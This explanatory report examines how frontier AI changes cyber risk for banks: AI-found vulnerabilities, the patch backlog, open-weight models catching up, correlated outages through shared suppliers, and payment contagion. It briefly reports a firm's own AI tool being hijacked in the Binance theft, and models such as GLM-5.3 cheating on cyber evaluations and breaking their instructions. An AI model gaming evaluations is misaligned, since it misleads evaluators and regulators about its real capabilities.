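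The attacker used AI to find weaknesses and compromise particular services, and CrowdStrike thought this had made several intrusions possible in a short time. But the company also said the attacker used AI alongside traditional hacking methods. Two of the known entry points were ordinary systems, one where brokers check the progress of loans and one that supports employees working on their phones. The attacker did not need the strongest models. The reported harm was stolen data, with no sign that payments stopped. In the ESRB's terms, this looks more like "systematic" risk than "systemic" risk.

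AI played a different role in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the exchange's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the largest of these cases provides little evidence of how well AI models can hack. It is better evidence that a firm's own AI tools can give attackers another way in.

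None of these attacks shut down an important financial service. That kind of harm may already have happened outside finance. Engadget reports that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack.

### Do attackers use most of the flaws that AI finds?

Attackers have so far exploited very few recorded software vulnerabilities. The number recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Yet the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). An attacker needs only one good way into a system, and many flaws are hard to reach or give an attacker little of value.

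If attackers keep exploiting 1.4% of flaws, the number they exploit will still rise as the total grows. They would exploit about 700 of 50,000 flaws, and about 1,400 of 100,000. The figure is therefore good evidence that not every new flaw leads to an attack, but it doesn't show that the danger has stayed the same. It is also consistent with the IMF's October finding that software providers often have almost no time to patch before an attack, since attackers may exploit only a few flaws but do so very early.

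Results from the Zero Energy range slightly weaken another reason for calm, the IMF's point in May that closed, specialised financial software is harder to target. The range's main targets ran Windows, which is also closed, and the models still worked out enough about its internals to take control. But far more public information exists about Windows than about a program that only a few dozen banks use for their accounts. AISI's ranges don't simulate banks, so they can't show how much this obscurity protects such software.

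The Korean case suggests that attackers can often work around closed software. If they can get customer data from a service for loan brokers, they may not need to break into the system that records deposits. Closed software probably protects payments and account records, which matter most for financial stability, better than it protects customers' personal details.

### How long before anyone can download a model this capable?

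Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated on 16 October that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability. The estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is based on GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, the leading open model of the time, was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on cyber ranges, which demand more sustained work.

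In July it was unclear whether open models would also match the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu AI released in August, roughly matched Mythos Preview at one important skill, building exploits for known flaws. In Anthropic's tests on part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in how dangerous the model looks. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, note that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

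Some of these scores may be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with several stages, but also caught it breaking its instructions in separate tests. The problem extends beyond this model. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by an unintended shortcut may score higher than its hacking skill warrants, so lags of this kind are approximate.

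The lag gives firms a rough deadline. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and if Epoch's lag of six to seven months holds, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive in March or April 2027. Haigh, using a lag of four to six months, said it would probably happen during 2027. Attackers may therefore have such a model before the Bank of England has finished learning from its 2027 cyber stress test. In October, an unnamed executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

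Firms that can use the strongest closed models have those months to find and fix their own weaknesses, while firms without access face the same deadline with weaker tools. Some attacks leave no such time to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, published on 29 October, reports that its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

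## Can firms repair weaknesses as fast as AI finds them?

Firefox can update itself overnight, which limits how long its users are exposed to exploits like the ones Epoch AI built. A bank usually can't update a payment system that quickly.

### One flaw's route through a bank

Suppose that the mid-sized bank from the earlier example bought the component that reads its payment messages, and that this component has the overflow mistake described there.

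AI has shortened discovery more than any other step, but someone still has to confirm each candidate vulnerability a model finds. According to the Bank of England, by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 candidates in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the maintainers of 281 projects. The others weren't necessarily false alarms, but a maintainer can't do much with thousands of unchecked reports.

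Whoever confirms a flaw normally tells the supplier privately, so that the supplier can prepare a patch before attackers learn of it. The supplier has to reproduce the fault, change the code and make sure the change works for all its customers. AI can draft the code quickly, but engineers still have to check that it works. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) points out that some suppliers have fewer engineers than the large firms they serve. The article summarises discussions among firms and authorities in the information-sharing forum that the Bank opened in July.

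Publishing a patch exposes customers who haven't installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. AI now helps them turn a new patch into a working exploit within hours, according to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). The law firm adds that AI agents then look for the same weakness at many organisations at once.

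The bank's own work starts with triage, in which staff find out whether they run the affected version, on which machines, and which business services depend on it. An AI model can help a great deal if it has the bank's source code, list of systems and security design. A leak of this material could harm the bank, so firms have to decide how much to share with the model and may have to withhold some of it.

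Triage also gets harder when a bank runs its own AI searches. Firms told the FCA that models work best with specialist tools, checks on their output and human experts. The law firm Linklaters reports that without these, models produce many findings that are technically possible but hard to validate, prioritise or act on. As a remedy, the Bank's forum discussed having several specialised agents check each other's findings before an engineer sees them.

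Next the bank tests the patch. AI can write the tests and run them on a copy of the payment system, but the copy has to behave like the real one, including on the busiest day of the month. If the test involves another company's system, the bank may have to wait for that company.

Then someone has to approve the change and take responsibility if it goes wrong. Many firms also have change freezes, periods such as the end of the year when they allow only urgent changes. AI can prepare the approval paperwork, but it doesn't shorten a freeze. The Bank of England's July report lists complex change-management processes among the reasons repairs can be slow even when a firm knows about the weakness.

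Installing patches is awkward for a service that never closes. ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* quotes Phil Skelton of the security firm eSentire as saying that patching often takes "a back seat to business priorities like serving customers". eSentire sells security services, but patching does conflict with serving customers. That is one reason British regulators encourage hot patching, which installs a patch automatically without interrupting the service, though many older systems weren't built to allow it.

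Finally, the bank checks that the patch is on every affected machine and that the exploit no longer works. AI can do much of this by trying the exploit again. The bank also needs to check whether anyone used the flaw before it was patched, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

Some flaws can't be patched. The security company Check Point quotes a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, that out-of-support technology can't receive updates. If the supplier of the message component went out of business years ago, the bank can replace the component, isolate it from the rest of the network or watch it closely. Replacement is slow, and isolation could stop payments. A&O Shearman similarly says that during a live attack, taking systems offline to contain an intruder may push an important business service past its impact tolerance.

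### How long do firms have?

The British regulators said on 19 November that advanced AI can let attackers exploit vulnerabilities within hours or days, rather than the weeks or months they once needed (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026). This fits the IMF's October figures on how early attackers strike. The bank in the opening example took 12 days to install a patch, which would have been quick enough against attackers who needed weeks.

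In a September review by the FCA, firms reported that the discovery of vulnerabilities was accelerating faster than their ability to respond, and that the main difficulty was organisational readiness. These are firms' own accounts, not measured repair times, but firms have little reason to tell their regulator that they are falling behind if they aren't. A separate survey by the Bank of England and the FCA is consistent with this: 64% of respondents said that vulnerability management and patching had gained more management attention than any other area because of frontier AI, Financial News reports.

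A bank doesn't have to patch every flaw before attackers can exploit it, since they exploit only about 1.4% of those on record. It can't know for certain which ones they will choose, but it can make a reasonable guess from whether a system faces the internet, what the system does and whether an exploit is already circulating. It can then rush those patches and take more time over the rest. Better guesses may help a bank more than finding more flaws. AI could improve these guesses, although regulators warn that a model can produce different results when it runs the same assessment twice.

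### What happens when fixes pile up

In an illustrative example, a firm can deploy 200 serious fixes a month, but AI speeds up the discovery of weaknesses and the firm starts receiving 300. The backlog grows by 100 a month, so after six months 600 fixes are waiting. If the firm deals with them in order, the newest one waits three months. Fixing the most dangerous weaknesses first shortens the wait for those, but it lengthens the wait for the rest and leaves the backlog just as big.

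If the firm deployed 300 fixes a month instead, the backlog would stop growing, but the 600 old fixes would remain. To clear them in another six months, it would have to deploy 400 a month.

Every deployment can also break something. If each independently has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, the chance that *n* deployments cause no outage is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table also shows what happens if the firm tests more or less carefully.

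| Fixes deployed in a month | Chance that each causes an outage | Chance of at least one outage that month |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 400 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 300, with rushed testing | 0.2% | 45% |
| 400, with better testing | 0.05% | 18% |

Unless its testing improves, the firm in this example has more outages as it deploys more fixes, even though nobody attacks it.

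A flood of patches could threaten financial stability even without an attacker, as Bailey told the Treasury Committee. An outage at one firm is usually a nuisance, but a rise in the number of fixes affects every firm that uses the same software. The Bank of England advised firms to plan for that rise to last. If 20 firms each went from 200 deployments a month to 300, the average number with at least one resulting outage in a given month would rise from between three and four to about five. Most of those outages would probably be short. The danger grows if they last longer than customers can wait, or if one bad patch reaches all 20 firms on the same night, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers with a faulty update in 2024.

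Real fixes vary, although the example treats them as all alike. Some are harmless, while others change the software that records every account. Firms also install many fixes together, which reduces the number of deployments but makes it harder to tell which fix caused a fault.

### Has the flood arrived?

In the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, Whitehouse wrote that every organisation has "technical debt", a backlog of technical problems that builds up when people put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. Skilled people can now use AI to exploit that debt quickly and on a large scale. The NCSC therefore warned of a coming "forced correction" in software of all kinds, including open-source software, commercial products and online services, according to passages quoted in Computer Weekly. The patch wave is the rush of updates that would follow.

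Large software companies are already fixing far more vulnerabilities than usual. The Bank of England's July report gives an early example from the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose May update covered 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, up from the usual fewer than five a month. AI models scanning the company's code had found most of them. In October, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

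A bank had fewer than 1,400 separate patches to install that month, because it doesn't use every Microsoft product and Microsoft combines many Windows fixes into one update. But a bank that needs one urgent fix from a combined update has to install the others too, and if the update breaks something, removing it brings back the flaws it had fixed.

Microsoft has the engineers to produce fixes at this rate, so much of the remaining work falls on its customers. In open-source software, the fixes often don't exist yet. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This means only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

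VulnCheck's review was critical of Anthropic's programme, and the figure may make the problem look worse than it is, because some of the reports were probably recent and a maintainer may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Still, a bank can't install a patch that nobody has written, however good its patching process is. Keeping the details of unfixed flaws private gives some protection, but not for long if attackers can get a model that finds the same flaws.

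There is less evidence that rushing to patch causes outages, and the best-known case comes from outside finance. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency, among others. The US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to patching flaws that AI had found, the Associated Press reports in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

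One official's explanation for one outage, at an agency with plenty of security experts, makes the Bank's concern more believable, but it is little help in estimating how often patching will disrupt banks. JPMorgan Chase, the bank on the list, had an outage in the same week, but the cause may have been different.

### Why defenders could still come out ahead

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, thinks AI-assisted discovery of flaws could improve security in the long run if technology suppliers use it, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. There are good reasons to agree. A supplier has its product's full source code and can search it before release, when no customer is exposed. A flaw removed then never needs a patch. Once software is in use, one fix can protect thousands of customers, while an attacker has to break into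 each of them.

Code review is also getting cheaper. A small supplier that could never afford a security team can now have a model read every change to its code, draft fixes and write tests for them. If suppliers remove old flaws faster than they add new ones, the patch wave will eventually pass. That isn't guaranteed, because AI also lets companies write much more code.

Suppliers can go further and prevent whole classes of flaw. The NCSC suggests they use memory-safe languages and containment technologies, according to the newsletter CyberMaterial. A memory-safe language stops a program from writing outside the memory set aside for it, so an attacker could not have used the overflow in the example bank's message component to take over the program. Containment limits what an attacker can reach after breaking into one part of a system.

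Formal verification offers stronger assurance than testing, which checks only some inputs. It uses a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, to show that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. It used to be so slow that few companies tried it. The proofs for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced the work in October 2026.

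A proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. One of Anthropic's example proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A similar proof for the bank's message component could rule out the overflow. It wouldn't stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password or show that the bank never sends the same payment twice.

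These improvements will help a bank only once they are in the software it runs. Banks may have only months before open-weight models catch up with GPT-6 Astra, but replacing an old core banking system can take years. Until a bank replaces its old systems, it needs suppliers to fix the most dangerous flaws first, and it needs to install those fixes quickly without breaking its systems.

The benefits will probably be uneven. The Bank of England noted in July that some smaller firms have simpler systems than large ones because they buy more of their software. If their suppliers patch promptly and automatically, these firms could improve their security quickly with little effort. But they have fewer experts and less money to cope with a slow supplier or a failed patch.

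## Why is disruption at many firms at once a separate problem?

A small bank that buys its software from a good supplier may have fewer outages than one that writes its own. But if 20 small banks buy from that supplier, one bad patch can stop all of them at once, however careful each bank is. Disruption that hits many firms through a shared cause is called correlated disruption.

### Five ways to fail together

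The cause can be a piece of technology, but it can also be an attacker or even a sensible precaution.

- The banks run the same component. Each has its own copy of the message-reading program from the earlier example, so one exploit works against all of them, and each bank has to repair its own copy.
- The banks rent from the same supplier. If a cloud provider's data centre loses power, every bank that relies on it stops. The banks can't repair anything themselves, but they can all restart once the supplier has.
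- One attacker goes after many banks in parallel. The banks may have no software in common, and the attacker may use a different flaw each time.
- The banks use the same AI model, or agents with the same design. If an update makes a model reject valid payments, it will do so at every bank that lets it check payments.
- The banks all react to a threat in the same way. After news of a break-in at a software company, each bank may cut its connection to that company, and they all lose the service on the same day.

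The Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a forum that officials from the Bank of England and the FCA chair, discussed the AI version of this problem in February. Members noted that vendors often change their products at short notice and that firms have little control over this. Buying different models may not be enough to avoid the problem, since members thought that fast, autonomous agents with shared dependencies could still fail in similar ways. They also said that a precaution could cause harm, for example if a kill switch shut off an AI system but also held up payments across the financial system.

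In contagion, by contrast, one firm fails first and its failure then harms others. From outside, contagion and simultaneous disruption can look alike. On 16 November 2026, customers of eight large American banks complained on Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, according to Jagran Josh's *US Bank Outage 2026* (2026). A software release had introduced a bug at one bank, JPMorgan Chase, but some people on social media concluded that someone was attacking the whole industry. IBTimes UK's *Are US Banks Under Cyberattack?* reports that, according to Chase, other banks might have seen slower transactions only on payments involving Chase. U.S. Bank and the operator of the payment network Zelle both said their systems were working.

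Chase was posting transactions normally again by about 6:30 that evening, which removed the cause of the delays elsewhere. If all eight banks had been running the faulty release, eight teams would have had to repair it. Correlated disruption can also set off contagion, because banks whose systems still work may be waiting for payments from banks whose systems don't.

### Twenty banks and one shared component

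Suppose 20 banks each have a 2% chance of an outage in any month. That rate is roughly realistic. European financial firms reported 3,383 major IT incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%* (2026). That works out at 1.5% a month for each firm.

If the outages are independent, the chance that exactly *k* banks have one in a given month is C(20, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* banks from 20. Summing this over *k* from 5 to 20 gives about 0.0000386, so five or more banks have an outage in the same month about once every 26,000 months, or roughly every 2,200 years.

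Now suppose that half of each bank's risk comes from one component that all 20 use. The component fails in 1% of months, causing an outage at every bank, and each bank also has about a 1% chance of a separate outage. Five or more banks now go down in about 1 month in 100, or once in eight years. The real gap is even wider, because independent outages in the same month would rarely fall on the same day.

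The average number of outages is 0.4 a month in both cases. The system with the shared component looks calmer most of the time because so many of its outages happen together. At least one bank has an outage in only 19% of months, compared with 33% when outages are independent.

A supervisor who looks at one bank can't tell which system the bank belongs to. In either system, the bank has an outage about once every 50 months, and its controls and recovery plans may be equally good. Even pooling the records of all 20 banks may not help, because there is a 55% chance that the shared component never fails in five years. The supervisor could then compare every outage date and find nothing unusual. To see the danger before the shared component fails, someone has to find out what the banks depend on.

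The Bank of England notes that the FPC's March 2024 approach to operational resilience already stressed the resilience of the whole system as well as that of individual firms. EU law now requires most financial firms to keep a register of their IT suppliers, which makes some shared dependencies visible. In Sweden, about one supplier in ten has at least 50 contracts across more than 20 financial firms, according to a study by the financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, reported in Realtid's *FI* (2026). But the ESRB warns that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain and open-source components, and that some firms don't have to keep one. Two banks could list different suppliers without knowing that both suppliers use the same open-source library.

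### What runs out when many banks need help

When one bank is down, its customers can use a card from another bank, other banks can take over some of its business, and a specialist security firm can send its best people. A contingency plan that counts on this help may be sensible for one bank, but if twenty banks are down at once, they can't all use the same spare capacity.

A second bank account protects a customer only if the second bank doesn't depend on the supplier that failed. A small bank that reaches the payment system through a larger one loses access if the larger bank fails. Financial market infrastructures have few substitutes even in normal times, which is why the ESRB considers them particularly vulnerable.

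Backup systems can also fail because too many users move to them at once. Microsoft's email and messaging services were down for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, with reports from 74 countries and territories. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) lists three causes: a dormant defect in Windows, some gateway capacity that was offline, and a spike in traffic as the Teams messaging service switched to its backup. A bank that planned to use email or Teams to coordinate its response to another incident would have needed a different way to reach people during the outage.

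Specialists are scarce too. Suppose there are enough of them to rebuild four banks at a time, and each rebuild takes a week. A single bank that needs help gets it immediately, but if all 20 need it at once, the last four wait four weeks before their rebuilds start. A bank with an impact tolerance of one day could have an excellent contract with a response firm and still miss its tolerance by a month. Replacement machines can also run short, since suppliers don't stock enough for every customer to rebuild in the same week.

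### What happened in real outages

The CrowdStrike incident of July 2024 came from a faulty update to a component that many firms shared. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but it had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Staff had to repair many of these by hand, so the disruption lasted for days at some firms. The incident cost large American companies an estimated total of over $5 billion and led to more disputed payments. Monica Eaton, who runs a company that handles such disputes, said that support lines were overwhelmed and duplicate transactions slipped through, according to Varghese in *UAE residents*.

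During a cloud outage, customers mostly have to wait. Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the largest cloud providers, had an outage of about 15 hours in October 2025. Varghese reports that some customers saw a "payment failed" message although the money had left their accounts, and that others paid twice. Eaton named Lloyds, Halifax, Bank of Scotland and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as examples of services with failed or delayed transactions. The first three belong to one banking group, so the examples cover only two companies. Eaton expected the disputes to go on for weeks, so the financial effects of an outage can last much longer than the outage itself.

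On 20 October 2026, a power problem at one Google data centre in London affected 38 cloud services. CityNews reports that it disrupted banking apps in Britain, including those of Lloyds and Revolut, as well as Revolut's card payments, transfers and currency exchange across Europe. A second outage hit Revolut a week later. Lloyds had now had trouble with two cloud providers in about a year. Using more than one provider helps only if one can take over the other's work. A bank that divides its services between two providers is exposed to outages at both.

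A much shorter outage may be the most relevant case for AI. On 5 December 2025, the internet company Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of the world's web traffic, was changing its systems to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability in widely used web software. The change set off a bug in an older part of its network. According to IBTimes UK's *Banks, Shopify, Zoom Hit Again* (2025), several banks' websites went down for about 25 minutes, as did four large Indian stockbroking platforms during trading hours. Affected organisations had no workable backup, and some brokers told clients to manage their orders on WhatsApp. The outage-tracking site Downdetector was also inaccessible, which made it harder to find out who else had the problem.

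Cloudflare's outage was close to what Bailey warned about, disruption without an attacker. It shows that a change a supplier makes to defend against one flaw can take many financial firms offline, though one case can't show how often such changes will go wrong.

None of these outages became a financial crisis. Most of the incidents in the EU's 2025 figures were also small, with nearly 60% affecting fewer than 1,000 clients and fewer than 18% affecting the firm's financial counterparties. Nearly a third began with a supplier or another outside organisation, and almost 8% affected more than ten countries. The ECB said in November 2026 that no cyber incident had become systemic in the euro area's banking system, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). This is good evidence that the system can absorb correlated outages that last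 hours and leave the data intact, but much weaker evidence that it could absorb one that lasts a week.

### What would an intelligent attacker add?

In the 20-bank example, the shared component has a 1% chance of failing no matter how many banks use it. That assumption is reasonable for a power cut or a programming mistake. But attackers prefer valuable targets, and a component becomes more valuable as more banks adopt it, so an attack on it becomes more likely.

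An attacker can also choose when to strike. The Google outage happened on an ordinary Tuesday, but they could wait for a payday, or for a day when markets were already falling and investors urgently needed to move money.

Recovery is also harder after an attack than after an accident. After an accident, the supplier usually knows within hours what went wrong, and most of the records are still correct. An attacker may have corrupted the records, deleted the backups or kept a second way in. Every bank has to work out what the attacker did before it reconnects, and the banks may all need the same few specialists. NotPetya, one of the few real examples of a major cyber crisis that the ECB cites, was malware that spread in 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It made computers unusable at companies around the world, many of which had to rebuild their systems.

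An attacker can disrupt many banks at once even if they share no technology. If someone attacks all 20 banks in the example in the same week, with a one-in-four chance of success at each, five go down on average. According to the ESRB, financial stability has so far relied on attacks rarely succeeding or overlapping, and on advanced, coordinated attacks being expensive. AI threatens all three conditions. Realtid reports that Finansinspektionen expects that several AI agents working in parallel could make attacks more numerous and simultaneous, and that it concluded a system-wide cyberattack had become more likely.

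The closest real case is the South Korean campaign, which shows that one attacker with AI can target many banks within weeks. It doesn't show that an attacker can shut them all down on the same day, which would take much better timing and much deeper access than stealing customer data.

Only about 10% of the EU's major incidents in 2025 were related to cybersecurity, and in Sweden most of the cyberattacks were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic. Finansinspektionen warns that these figures don't mean the threat is low, because intruders can study a system for a long time without causing an incident that anyone would report. A denial-of-service attack may also be a distraction from a break-in elsewhere. The warning is fair, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how many hidden intruders there are.

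Few attackers would want to bring down a whole banking system, because thieves usually do better when banks work and accounts have money in them. Disruption at many banks is more likely to come from a hostile state acting deliberately, or from criminals who accidentally break something that more firms depend on than they realised.

### Would banks be safer with separate systems?

Large suppliers often run more secure systems than the ones they replace. They can afford specialists that a mid-sized bank can't. The ECB pointed out that they may also have privileged access to the most advanced AI models and the expertise to use them to protect their own and their clients' systems. One fix from a supplier also covers all its customers.

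Running its own machines does not make a bank reliable either. The Chase outage in November began in hardware on the bank's own premises. In Sweden, internal system failures were the most common root cause of serious IT incidents, although 48.7% of incidents had some link to an outside supplier.

The table compares the choices in the 20-bank example. In its last row, a better supplier reduces the shared component's monthly chance of failing from 1% to 0.2%.

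| Arrangement | Average outages a month | Five or more banks down | All 20 down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | 0.4 | 1 month in 26,000 | Practically never |
| One shared component | 0.4 | 1 month in 100 | 1 month in 100 |
| Two components, each used by 10 banks | 0.4 | 1 month in 50 | 1 month in 10,000 |
| One shared component, five times as reliable | 0.24 | 1 month in 500 | 1 month in 500 |

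Every bank in the last row is safer than it would be with a separate system, and the average number of outages is 40% lower, so each bank has good reason to move to the shared supplier. But outages at five or more banks at once are about 50 times as common as they would be with separate systems.

Whether the reliable shared component is better than separate systems depends on how much more harm outages do when they hit every bank at once. Each month, the shared component prevents 0.2 single-bank outages on average but adds a 0.2% chance that all 20 banks go down. The two balance if an outage at all 20 banks does 100 times as much harm as an outage at one, which means that each bank's outage does five times as much harm because the other banks are down too.

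That seems unlikely if customers lose their banking apps for 25 minutes. It is quite plausible if they can't make payments for several days, because they have no alternative and the banks are all waiting for the same specialists. So the argument that shared suppliers are more secure is strongest for short outages and for services people can do without for a while. It is weaker for payments and settlement, and weaker still if attackers are drawn to the shared component, which may then be less reliable than it has been in the past.

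Splitting the banks between two components doubles how often a large group of them goes down, but it almost always leaves the other half working, which gives many customers a working bank to use instead. This only helps if the two components have separate faults, and two competing products may contain the same open-source library or run in the same data centre. Diversity also costs money, because suppliers have to maintain two products and fewer engineers know each one well. A bank that runs both products to protect itself also has twice as many patches to test, at a time when patches are already piling up.

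## How could a cyber outage become a financial crisis?

Most outages cause nothing worse than late payments and annoyed customers. An outage becomes a financial crisis only if it harms firms whose own systems still work, and enough of them then cut back on payments, lending or trading. The Bank of England lists three routes: operational contagion, financial contagion and loss of confidence. In a bad case, all three would probably happen together.

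### From a stuck payment to an insolvent bank

Banks pay each other by moving money between accounts at the central bank. Fedwire, the main American system for large payments, moves the money when it receives the sender's instruction, without any action by the receiving bank. A bank whose computers are down can therefore receive money all day but not send any. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, call such a bank a "liquidity black hole".

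Suppose Bank B starts the day with £2 billion in its account. It has to pay Bank A £3 billion and expects £3 billion from A. Normally both payments go through during the day, and B ends with the £2 billion it started with. If A can't send anything, B runs out after paying £2 billion and still owes A £1 billion. Nobody has lost any money yet, but B's £2 billion is in A's account, and A can't send it back.

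If A's systems fail in the afternoon, after it has sent £2 billion, B can make all its payments and still have £1 billion left. An early failure therefore drains more money, but a late one leaves less time to find cash elsewhere before the payment system closes.

B can protect itself by holding back what it owes A, if it notices the problem in time. But B may not know which other banks are in trouble, so it may also hold back what it owes Bank C, which was counting on that money to pay someone else. When each bank takes precautions like this, the shortage spreads.

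The disruption is worse if the attacker has damaged A's records. Fedwire payments are final, so A can't simply cancel a wrong one. Eisenbach and colleagues thought a bank in this position would be unlikely to keep paying and might stop to rebuild its data. A dealer that sold bonds to A yesterday may not know whether A has a record of the trade. If the attacker got in through widely used software, the dealer also can't be sure its other trading partners are unaffected, and the safest choice may be to stop trading with all of them.

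Many trades also require margin, which is cash or securities that a trader hands over to cover possible losses. When prices move, the trader may have to provide more margin within hours. A bank that can't send money will miss the deadline even if it has enough to pay. The clearing house then has to decide whether the bank is insolvent or only offline. If it treats the missed payment as a default, it may sell the bank's positions.

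Depositors have less reason to hurry when an outage stops everyone from withdrawing than in an ordinary bank run, where the first to withdraw get paid and the last may not. But Eisenbach and colleagues point out that clients may instead leave the parts of the bank that still work, and that rumours could lead people to withdraw from banks that haven't been attacked. The affected bank may also face a rush of withdrawals when it reopens.

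Firms that are short of cash borrow it or sell assets. If many of them sell the same bonds at once, their price falls and everyone who holds those bonds loses money, including firms that had no outage. Disputed payments and failed trades add to the losses. Once a firm's losses exceed its capital, it is insolvent, and another loan won't make it solvent.

| Step | Does it take several firms? | What makes it worse |
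|---|---|---|
| Other banks run short of cash | No, if the bank that stops paying is large enough | An early start, or an outage of several days |
| Firms stop trading with each other | No, but doubt about who else is affected spreads it | Damaged records |
| Depositors leave | One bank can suffer a run alone; a wider run needs doubts about other banks | A long outage, or poor information |
| Forced sales push prices down | Usually, unless the firm is very large | Markets that are already falling |
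| Losses make firms insolvent | Not for one failure, but usually for a crisis | Damaged records and heavy borrowing |

### What if one of the biggest banks couldn't pay for a day?

Eisenbach and colleagues quantified the early steps using records of payments between American banks in 2018. About $2.8 trillion moved through Fedwire on an average day, and the five most active banks sent close to half of it. For each day, they removed every payment that one of these five sent and recalculated how much money every other bank would have had left that evening. They counted a bank as impaired if its balance fell far enough below its usual level.

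On average, only 6% of institutions became impaired, but they included some very large banks and held 38% of the banking system's assets, excluding those of the bank under attack. In the version that Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, the average share of assets is 31%.

An impaired bank has much less cash than usual, but it hasn't failed, and in many cases it could borrow what it needs. The study is good evidence that the shortage would spread widely within a day, but it doesn't show that a third of the banking system would collapse.

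The 2021 revision of the working paper also tests other kinds of outage:

| Outage | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One top-five bank can't send payments for a day | Impaired banks hold 38% of assets; almost 10% of metropolitan areas suffer severe disruption |
| A supplier to several large and medium-sized banks fails | Impaired banks hold 60% of assets |
| A group of American banks, each with under $10 billion in assets, stops paying | Can impair at least one of the largest institutions on 9% of days |
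| The same, with banks of up to $50 billion | On 40% of days |
| Banks under $10 billion, plus branches of foreign banks of that size | On 72% of days |
| The attack continues for five days | The average shortfall across the system grows from $122 billion to $1 trillion |

The results for small banks come from a reverse stress test, which starts from a bad outcome and looks for events that could cause it. They show that certain groups of small banks could cause trouble for a very large bank, though a random group might not. An attacker would have to know which banks to choose, or hit so many that the choice didn't matter. This is a reason to take small banks' defences seriously, even though no single one is important to the system.

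The damage also depends on the date of the attack. An attack on one of the worst days of the year for the whole system would do about 11% more damage than one on a typical day. An attacker who knew the worst date for a particular large bank could add another 38%.

When the economists let other banks hold back payments to protect themselves, the share of the system that became impaired grew by only about 1%, but many more payments failed to go through. Other banks held back close to one day's worth of American economic output on average, and the amount could exceed 2.5 days' worth. Annual American output was roughly $20 trillion in 2018, so 2.5 days of it is well under a tenth of what Fedwire handles on an average day. The harm would depend on which payments were missing. A company can usually wait a day to move money between its own accounts, but it may not be able to wait to pay its staff.

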